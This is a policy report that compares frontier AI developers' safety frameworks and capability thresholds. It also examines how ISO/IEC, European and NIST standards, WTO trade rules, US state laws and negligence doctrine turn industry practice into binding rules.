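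Or suppose that the model, once connected to laboratory equipment, could make the known pathogen without human help. If the pathogen is regulated, OpenAI would have to classify the model as Critical and halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Under Anthropic's biological thresholds, the model would stay at the lower level because the weapon is not new.

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI add further variations. On the wording in METR's December 2025 comparison, each would handle the original model differently:

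- Microsoft has four levels and distinguishes attackers by education. Help for people with a science education would put the model at High. If it significantly lowered the barriers for people with little skill, it would be Critical.
- Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. On a plain reading, a model that gave novices no more help than an existing rival could fall short of the critical level. If a model does reach that level and Meta cannot reduce the risk, it promises to stop development.
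- Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. METR finds conditions for halting deployment in its framework but none for halting development.
- xAI describes numerical thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". The word "may" makes it difficult to show that the company has broken a promise if it uses something else.

### Why labels do not carry across companies

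These differences matter because companies announce their results with labels such as "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* describes a model that, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks on many hardened targets without a human directing it at every stage.

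OpenAI can still release a model it rates Critical. Its rule requires a halt to development only until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and was holding back its largest planned run of that kind. The company still went on to prepare Astra for release, with stronger safeguards.

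If Anthropic had built the same model, its current policy would have given it no cyber label, because none of the policy's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic could still have restricted the model, and the model's abilities might have been relevant to the threshold for misaligned AI. But a customer or regulator who compared the two companies' announcements might wrongly conclude that Anthropic's model was safer.

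The word "critical" is confusing because companies use it differently. At OpenAI it means the higher of two levels, and at Microsoft the highest of four. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and Amazon calls its own Critical Capability Thresholds. A model can therefore reach one of these thresholds while remaining far below OpenAI's Critical level.

Anthropic's biological thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, only partly match OpenAI's High and Critical levels. CB-1, which covers known weapons, is close to High. CB-2, which covers novel weapons, uses a different test from Critical. To reach CB-2, a model must replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Critical requires only that the model enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. A model that helped an expert do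 this without replacing the specialists could reach Critical but not CB-2.

The consequences differ even more. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop development until it has specified the necessary safeguards. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic must extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and share policy recommendations on the most worrying threats with policymakers. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security at roughly the fourth level of a scale from the research institute RAND, but it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

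The gap is easier to see for automated AI research, where the thresholds contain numbers. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is whether a model cuts the time needed for a generation of improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024. One of Anthropic's is whether the rate of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains the doubling. If automation tripled the rate of progress, that could meet Anthropic's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's speed test. However, Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not count a case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep overall progress constant.

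Even within one company, a label can be hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It has since revised the threshold twice, in April and July. The meaning of ASL (AI Safety Level) has changed too. It once described both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 it has described only safeguards. Comparing ASL-3 with OpenAI's High therefore means comparing a set of safeguards with a level of capability.

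A shared measure might help, and OpenAI has proposed one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants common standards that would require developers to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model passes a set capability limit. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. For now, though, perplexity scores are almost as hard to compare as the different labels they would replace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its own internal code.

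### How good are the frameworks?

The study that graded twelve developers' frameworks in December 2025 suggests that the developers have converged on a poor standard. Even a framework combining the leading practices would score only 54%. The frameworks therefore leave out some of the same things, and a minimum based on current practice would leave them out too.

A typical company scores about 18% and could triple that by adopting only practices that at least one competitor already uses. But the score measures what companies have written down, so a company with a modest framework and careful staff could behave better than one with an excellent framework that nobody follows.

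Critics who read individual frameworks closely have found weaknesses that a count of elements would miss. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, criticizes OpenAI for not committing to a particular level of assurance that its safeguards work, for making cyber capability the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and for not having worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The last criticism looks prescient after Astra, because the framework left the Critical standard to be specified later and OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

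In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reviewers at GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, took a more favourable view of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. They welcome the new risk reports and published safety goals because they make the company more transparent, but note that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. They also prefer an honest statement of limits to promises that a company won't keep. This is a fair point, but such a statement makes the policy less useful as a minimum, because an honest company can still set its requirements low.

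### Independent agreement or copying?

Agreement among a dozen companies would be good evidence that their conclusions were right if they had studied the risks separately, but much weaker evidence if most of them had adapted a few early documents.

Agreement between companies is stronger evidence that a threshold is right if they chose it independently. Suppose one of two possible thresholds is right, both are equally likely at first, and a company that studies the question picks the right one 70% of the time. If three companies choose independently and agree, the chance that they are right rises to about 93%. If two of them copy the third, the chance stays at 70%, and more companies copying it would not raise it.

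There is plenty of evidence that developers have copied from one another. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. A year later Anthropic said it aimed to offer an example that others might draw on. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing risks. Google DeepMind's framework links to documents from METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Forum.

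In April 2025, OpenAI decided to track a risk if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Two months later, the Forum's taxonomy listed four features of a risk that deserves such treatment, and they match four of OpenAI's five criteria. Meta and OpenAI both belong to the Forum, so treating the three as separate sources would probably mean counting much of the same reasoning three times.

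People who change jobs may also spread ideas. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, though they left before either company had a framework. The footnotes and links are better evidence because they show which documents the writers consulted.

Still, copying can't explain all of the agreement. Companies could leave out biological weapons, as Cohere did, even though Anthropic had included them. METR also cites direct assessments of biological risk by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and RAND, which does not sell frontier models. The agreement that biological risk deserves attention therefore has more independent support than the agreement on where to set the threshold. The many small differences in wording also suggest that the companies thought about what they borrowed. A company that examines a rival's rule and keeps it provides some evidence for the rule, though less than if it had reached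 it independently.

Companies might also agree because each has an interest in rules that leave it free to decide. The frameworks' qualifiers may be vague because nobody knows how to be more precise, or because the companies prefer to keep them vague. It isn't possible to tell which from the texts alone, but agreement on vague wording should count for less than agreement on a rule that is demanding for every company.

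The recent interest in safety cases is a more encouraging sign. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Google DeepMind already uses safety cases, according to ConductAtlas, and Anthropic now prefers "strong arguments" for safety to fixed lists of controls. OpenAI models its approach on other safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power, which have long experience of preventing disasters. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and in those industries someone outside the company usually examines the argument. Anthropic warns that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and suggests that third parties should decide which arguments are adequate.

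Copying can also spread weaker rules. GovAI's reviewers hope that other companies will adopt risk reports like Anthropic's, but they worry that some will use Anthropic's rewrite of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If the frameworks are similar mainly because companies follow a few leaders, other companies may lower their requirements when a leader does.

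## What do the formal standards bodies add?

Changing a consensus standard takes a vote, so no single company can weaken one as it can its own framework. The formal standards bodies could supply the stability that company documents lack if they had settled what a developer must do before releasing a dangerous model. By late 2026, they had published a good deal about AI but little about the most capable models.

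### How ISO makes a standard

Most international AI standards come from Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and the IEC. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating members and 25 observers.

The procedural rules that ISO and the IEC share lay down the main steps:

1. A member proposes a subject. Work begins if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve and at least five promise to send experts.
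2. A working group of experts writes a draft, and the national bodies comment on it, sometimes over several rounds.
3. The national bodies vote on the draft over twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. If the draft still needs technical changes, a final vote follows. ISO and the IEC then publish the standard and review it at least every five years.

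The whole process takes 18, 24 or 36 months. If a country had proposed a standard on frontier testing on the day of the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, it would be due in May 2027 on the longest schedule.

Consensus in these bodies means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. It doesn't require unanimity, but a fairly small minority can still block a draft. If all 45 participating members voted and nobody else did, a draft would need thirty approvals, and twelve objections would block it. If fifteen of those members abstained, eight objections would be enough. Abstentions matter because members from the Global South often abstain, according to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees.

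The experts are usually paid by their employers or volunteer their time, as ISO does not pay them. One interviewee contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is longer than ISO's shortest schedule for developing a standard. Some interviewees described large companies placing experts on several national committees, where they can influence several countries' votes.

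The frontier companies were not the most active ones. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* now lists SC 42 among the bodies the company takes part in, but omits how many people it sends and what they propose.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. It specifies a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles, records and checks through which an organisation controls its work. Outside auditors can certify a company against it. Roberts and Ziosi name it as an exception to the low adoption of AI standards and cite Anthropic and Infosys among its adopters.

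The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its role, the people its AI affects, and the scope of the management system | Which products and departments are in scope |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | What the policy aims at |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria; plan how to assess and treat risks and effects on people and society | How much risk is acceptable |
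| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documentation | How much to spend |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes | The intervals |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor the system, audit it internally and report to senior management | What to measure |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and keep improving | Which remedy to use |

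A capability threshold would belong in clause 6, which requires the company to write criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. The standard supplies no criteria of its own. An annex adds 38 controls, including documented criteria for testing a system and a plan for its release. A company may omit a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

Two certified developers might both find that their models double novices' success in an experiment on biological weapons. The auditor would check whether each had set criteria in writing, applied them and kept records. If the first had decided in advance that a doubling was serious and the second that it wasn't, the first could add safeguards, the second could release its model unchanged, and both could keep their certificates. But a developer that had no criteria, or ignored its own, should fail the audit. This is an advance on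 the Forum's reports, which nobody audits.

The standard sets no threshold because it applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI, from a bank with a customer chatbot to a frontier laboratory, and a limit on help with pathogens would mean little to the bank. It also certifies how an organisation works, and leaves the organisation to assess the safety of particular models. The certificate's scope is also worth checking, because a company may have certified a commercial product and left out the research group that trains its next model.

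### The European standards

In the European Union a standard can carry more weight, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes these standards for the EU's AI Act. Portail Qualité, a site of the Luxembourg government, lists 18 published documents and 35 under development.

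The most important formal standard so far is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC published as *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It specifies a quality management system, mainly for companies that sell AI systems the EU AI Act classes as "high-risk", such as those that rank job applicants. EVS, the Estonian standards body, calls it one of the first building blocks for compliance with the Act.

The committee has shown it can work quickly. CEN-CENELEC sent the draft standard, *prEN 18286*, to national members for comment and a vote in October 2025, with publication forecast for January 2027. That same autumn, its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional shortcut. If the first national vote on a draft is positive, the committee may skip the final one and leave any comments for the next edition. Digital Policy Alert, a database of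 regulation, records the standard's adoption in July 2026. It isn't clear that EN 18286 needed the shortcut, since CEN-CENELEC also recorded a formal approval vote that closed in June.

Other drafts have moved more slowly. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1*, which covers how AI systems should log their activity, reached the first national vote only in May 2026. For *prEN 18229-1*, that was fifteen months after its due date, and publication is forecast for May 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that even a published standard has no special legal effect until the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

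The standards written for the EU AI Act hardly apply to frontier models. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, all from the planned rules for high-risk systems. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, for which the Commission has endorsed a code of practice instead. A frontier developer may still encounter EN 18286 when a customer builds the developer's model into a hiring tool, but the customer's quality system will cover hiring and won't include tests of whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

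### American guidance on testing and misuse

NIST has written much more directly about frontier AI. This work comes largely from the former US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, recently, CAISSI. All the documents are voluntary.

Of the standards bodies' documents, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the closest to the companies' safety frameworks. It is a second draft. NIST invited comments on it until March 2025 (*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*), and no final version seems to have followed. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put risk thresholds first among five changes it wanted.

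Other documents concern measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on how to run benchmarks, with comments due by March 2026. In February 2026, NIST published a guide to the statistical analysis of benchmark results. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains the guide's main distinction, between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its likely accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly is 80% accurate on that set. If the 100 questions are a random sample of a much larger pool, its accuracy on the pool could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. If a developer declares a new model safe because it scored three points below an old one, the difference may be due to chance.

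NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the most relevant draft on 24 November. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the American government's new official term for AI. The Forum's biological threshold depends on uplift, so an agreed way to measure it would remove one reason companies' results are hard to compare. Companies would still need to agree how much uplift is unacceptable. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. It has also issued guidance on incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

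The centre also tests models. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that by May the centre had completed more than forty evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards. That gives American officials experience that few standards committees have. But the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described a small office in some trouble, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and former officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Other countries can use NIST's methods, but they can't learn much from unpublished results, and they may hesitate to rely on an office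 whose findings the White House could influence.

### The Appia Foundation

A newer body, the Appia Foundation, aims to connect the formal standards with practical testing. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced it on 17 June. Its thirteen initial members include three of the Forum's six members (Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and industrial and financial companies such as Siemens, Ericsson and Mastercard. The Forum's other three members, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, are not among the initial members.

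Appia plans to turn general standards, such as those from ISO and the IEC, into specifications that an assessor can check. One layer will contain requirements and guidance, and another will contain what assessors need to test them. The specifications will be modular, so a company evaluates only the parts relevant to its role. If a model developer has shown that its model meets a module, a hospital software firm that builds on the model can reuse the evidence instead of repeating the tests. However, any mistake in the developer's evidence would also affect every firm that reuses it.

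Whether Appia covers frontier risks depends on which modules it writes. Most of the initial members use AI in ordinary products or help others do so, and their statements are about trust, insurance and compliance. OpenAI is more ambitious. Its vice president of global affairs, Ann O'Leary, said in the launch announcement that Appia could help turn "emerging frontier AI practices into open specifications and technical standards". The announcement sets no capability threshold and no date for a first specification.

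### What trade law could add

An ISO standard may have an advantage over a company document because trade law gives international standards a formal role. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds all 166 WTO members, including the United States and China. Under Article 2.4, a government that regulates products must use a relevant international standard as a basis for its rules, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows such a standard for certain aims, including safety and national security, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other governments can try to rebut that presumption.

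If SC 42 published a standard way of testing models for biological danger, a country that preferred its own test might have to justify the difference, though in practice it would have room to do so. Roberts and Ziosi describe the exceptions in Article 2.4 as broad, and note that countries' standards do diverge. In a 2002 dispute over the labelling of sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body also ruled that the complaining country had to prove that the international standard would have been effective and appropriate.

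Article 2.4 has a more serious weakness as a basis for an international minimum, because it applies only once a government has decided to regulate. It can bring the rules of strict countries closer together, but it doesn't require other countries to adopt any. It could even hold strict countries back. If the ISO test were weak, copying it would be the legally safe choice, and a government that required a better test would be open to a legal challenge.

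In *US–Tuna II*, a 2012 ruling, the Appellate Body considered which documents count as international standards. The United States restricted the use of "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, and Mexico argued that the United States should have used the definition from an international agreement on dolphin conservation. The Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body with recognised activities in standardisation whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. It rejected Mexico's argument because new countries could join the dolphin agreement only if the existing parties invited them by consensus.

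A Forum report would fail this test more clearly than the dolphin agreement did, because the Forum admits only companies that can build or deploy frontier models, so a national standards body can't join. The European standards and NIST's guidance would also fail, because they come from regional and national bodies. An ISO standard would very probably pass. A challenger could argue that many countries can't afford to send experts, and that the ruling drew on a WTO committee decision calling for openness at every stage of drafting. That argument would probably lose, because high costs are different from a closed membership.

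Companies' own text could still reach ISO through the procedure for Publicly Available Specifications, in which an outside organisation submits a finished document and the national bodies vote on it. The Joint Development Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts Appia, has used this procedure for its SPDX specification, a format for listing the components of software, which became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. Appia could in principle do the same with frontier practices. The national bodies would then be voting on a text that companies had largely finished, and Roberts and Ziosi warn that such fast routes risk corporate capture because they involve less scrutiny.

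All of this assumes that the agreement applies to frontier AI, but it often may not. The agreement covers goods and expressly excludes services. Most people use a frontier model over the internet while it runs on the developer's computers, which looks like a service. A robot with a model inside it is a good, and model weights that anyone can download are harder to classify. Services come under a separate WTO agreement. In sectors where a country has accepted commitments, that agreement only requires judges to take account of the international standards the country already applies.

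The agreement also fits poorly with the rules that frontier developers face. A technical regulation lays down a product's characteristics or how it is produced, but a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident concerns the company's conduct, as does most of ISO/IEC 42001. Enforcement is also uncertain. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, and since then a government that loses a case has been able to leave it unresolved by appealing. Trade law might help to align the testing of AI in cars or medical devices, but it gives governments little reason to regulate frontier developers.

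### Speed and legitimacy

Roberts and Ziosi studied what role international standards can play in governing advanced AI. They interviewed fifty people, including people who write standards, people in rival consortia, and people in the governments and companies that use standards. They chose this range deliberately, because people who write standards have an interest in having more of them. Their case study, bias in language models, is a hard subject for a body that needs consensus. One interviewee said that a system built to an American rule of thumb on fair selection would be illegal to deploy in Britain. Governments are unlikely to disagree so sharply about whether a model should help someone make a pathogen, though they may well disagree about how much risk to accept.

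The two researchers conclude that ISO and similar bodies should write higher-level rules on well-established problems rather than try to standardise the frontier itself. They recommend that these bodies work with faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI institutes, that can write the detailed technical specifications. They reject the idea that consortia should replace ISO, as newer groups did for internet standards, because safety standards are not self-enforcing, as internet protocols and railway gauges largely are.

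For biological risk, an ISO standard might require the basic procedures that the Forum leaves optional, such as finishing an assessment before release. Experts would name the tests in a separate specification that they revise every few months. This division of work is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision, how much uplift is too much, to whoever writes the specification. If a group of companies writes it, the ISO standard could give official weight to a threshold that no country had voted on.

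Fast revision is useful when the technology changes quickly, and a new type of attack might make it necessary. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July, a rate of about fourteen revisions in the 18 months of ISO's shortest schedule. But a company can also remove a safeguard just as quickly, and a slow process makes that harder.

The case that formal bodies add legitimacy is also mixed. Unlike any company framework, ISO gives a vote to countries that have no frontier developer but could still suffer from a dangerous model. That vote is worth less if a country can't afford to take part in the drafting. Similar concerns have come up in Europe, where the European Ombudsman has dealt with a complaint from a group that had questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. Public grants for independent experts,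 which Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees asked for, would help broaden participation without slowing the work much.

SC 42 could start with the procedures, which don't depend on agreement about uplift. If a country proposed such a standard at the end of 2026, it would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest.

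## How does industry practice become law?

Legislators have begun regulating frontier AI without waiting for an ISO standard. California passed a law on frontier developers in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models. All of these laws rely to some extent on what the companies already do. A statute can refer to industry practice, treat it as proof of compliance, or require a company to follow a policy it has published. A court can also use industry practice to decide whether a company was careless. The risk to a company that departs from industry practice depends on which of these applies.

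### A reference in the statute

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. It requires them to publish a frontier AI framework describing how they approach ten subjects. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", which is broad enough to cover both ISO's standards and the Forum's reports.

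But the law only requires a developer to describe its approach to "industry-consensus best practices", not to adopt any of them. It doesn't define the term or name anyone to decide what counts. A developer could probably satisfy the clause by writing that its staff read the Forum's reports and adopt whatever they find useful. Under the law, developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practice in the transparency reports that accompany new models.

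The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects as California's law, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. California's word is "approaches", which Illinois kept. The difference could matter in a dispute, because a company can approach a subject without doing much about it.

SB 53 gives more force to federal documents on incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and it violates California law if it fails to do so. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a suitable NIST document on incidents could become binding in this way on any developer that chose it. If companies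 had helped to shape that document, as the Forum tried to do with NIST's guidance on misuse, their practice would have become law through it. Illinois has a similar mechanism, but the federal document must also require independent audits.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a more direct route in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), under which federal agencies could start a formal process for setting standards, draw minimum safety measures from the companies' commitments, and hold every company to them. SB 53 gives no agency that power. California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, but only on updating the definitions of the models and developers the law covers.

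### Proof of compliance in Europe

The EU AI Act gives industry practice a larger role. It regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). That threshold is a tenth of the American one. Article 55 requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It states these duties in only a few lines, so companies need more detail to know what will satisfy the regulator.

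Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill the gap. The Commission's AI Office organises the drafting and may invite the companies to take part. Independent experts led the drafting of the first code, which was contentious, and it was published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the member states endorsed it as adequate three weeks later. One of its three chapters sets out ten commitments on safety and security.

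Under Articles 53 and 55, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The Code gives a company an accepted way to show compliance, but the Commission still decides whether the company has complied. A harmonised standard would have a stronger effect, because a company that followed it would have a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covered. No harmonised standard exists for these models yet, so the Code is the main guide to what the Commission expects.

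Companies don't have to sign the Code. Meta refused, but it must still show "alternative adequate means of compliance" with Article 55. A company that doesn't sign therefore has more to prove and can expect more questions. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company has made under a code. The Commission can't fine a company just for refusing to sign, but a company that refuses and then handles systemic risks badly may find it harder to defend itself.

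### Holding a company to its own framework

Industry practice becomes most directly enforceable through a company's own framework. The promises companies made at Seoul in 2024 were voluntary, but California's SB 53 now requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The state's attorney general can sue for a penalty if the company "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The New York law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) include the same ground for a penalty.

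Because the laws enforce whatever the company wrote, a more specific promise carries more legal risk. Suppose one developer's framework promises that before every release it will test a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, as the Forum advises. A second developer's framework promises to consider industry guidance where appropriate. If both release a model without the test, the attorney general would have a clear case against the first company and hardly any against the second. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the first company to make its promise vaguer.

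The laws partly limit this problem. A framework must cover all ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, so a company can't simply leave out the difficult ones. The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules require a company to have a framework and describe its conduct honestly, but they don't require the framework to be demanding.

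A company can also change its framework, and SB 53 does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. The company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore remove a test on 1 March, release a model without running that test on 2 March, and publish the new framework on 31 March. The transparency report due at release might reveal the omission, because it must summarise the company's risk assessments.

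New York's law was originally stricter than California's, and the two converged because New York weakened its own. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, the version enacted in December 2025 prohibited a company from deploying a model that posed a risk of critical harm. In March 2026 the state replaced that text with one close to California's, without the prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

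The similarity lets companies run one compliance programme for every state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have effectively created a national standard, because developers operate their models nationwide, including in those states. OpenAI supports this approach and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois bill passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A requirement that the leading developers already largely met was presumably easier to pass than one that would have stopped a release.

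### Industry custom in court

Even without an AI-specific law, someone harmed by a model might sue its developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. To decide what reasonable care was, courts often look at what other companies in the industry do.

The classic American case on this question is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Only one tug line supplied radios as a general practice at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable. He accepted that reasonable care is usually common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts "must in the end say what is required".

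The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, treats following a custom as evidence that a company was careful and departing from one as evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. If a developer skipped a test that all its rivals ran, and an attacker then used a model ability that the test would have revealed, the victims could show the jury a Forum report as evidence that the test was well known and practical. A developer that followed every Forum report could still lose if it had ignored a cheap and obvious precaution.

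In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose an extra test costs $2 million and removes a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would cause $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so a careful developer would run the test even if no other company did. Nobody knows such probabilities precisely, and juries rarely decide cases by arithmetic. Still, the formula shows why an industry's low standards are a poor excuse when the possible harm is very large.

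Negligence law can therefore test whether a developer's precautions were good enough, a question that the three state statutes leave to the developer. It also has no $1 million limit on damages. But it usually operates after the harm. A plaintiff must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury, and a developer will blame the criminal who misused the model. Developers might ask for the more lenient treatment that American courts have traditionally given doctors, for whom professional custom often sets the standard of care. It is still uncertain how courts will respond to these arguments in a case about catastrophic misuse.

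The state laws leave this form of liability in place. SB 53's duties add to those in other laws without replacing them, so a company can't escape a negligence claim just by showing that it published a framework. Under New York's law, a developer may still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

A separate Illinois bill, introduced in February 2026 by Senator Bill Cunningham, who later co-sponsored SB 315, would take the opposite approach. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. If a similar rule had applied in 1928, the tugs' owner might have escaped liability by publishing a policy on weather reports. The bill also treats a developer as having met its publication conditions if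 it agrees to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, so a European code that companies helped write could protect them from lawsuits in Illinois.

### One duty, from Anthropic to Australia

The duty to publish a framework with thresholds began as one company's policy, and each later version kept some parts and changed others.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy's AI Safety Levels were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. It described the abilities that would move a model up a level and the safeguards each level required, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready. The policy was voluntary, and Anthropic set both the thresholds and the consequences itself.

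The Seoul Commitments of May 2024 kept three elements of Anthropic's policy, namely the use of thresholds, their link to safeguards and the promise to stop. They added fifteen more companies, a deadline, internal responsibilities and public reporting. They dropped the policy's specific content and let each signatory choose its own thresholds and safeguards. The Commitments don't credit Anthropic, but there is good circumstantial evidence of borrowing. Anthropic was a signatory, and a British government paper of October 2023 had already recommended "responsible capability scaling", a phrase very close to the title of Anthropic's policy.

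The EU Code of July 2025 again kept the main structure, in which signatories define tiers of risk and agree not to proceed with a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. The Code added four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also required companies to send their frameworks, and a report on each model, to the AI Office. But it narrowed the duty to publish to summarised versions, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Article 56 directs the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account, which gave the drafters a reason to borrow, although the article names no particular source. Several Seoul signatories also took part in the work.

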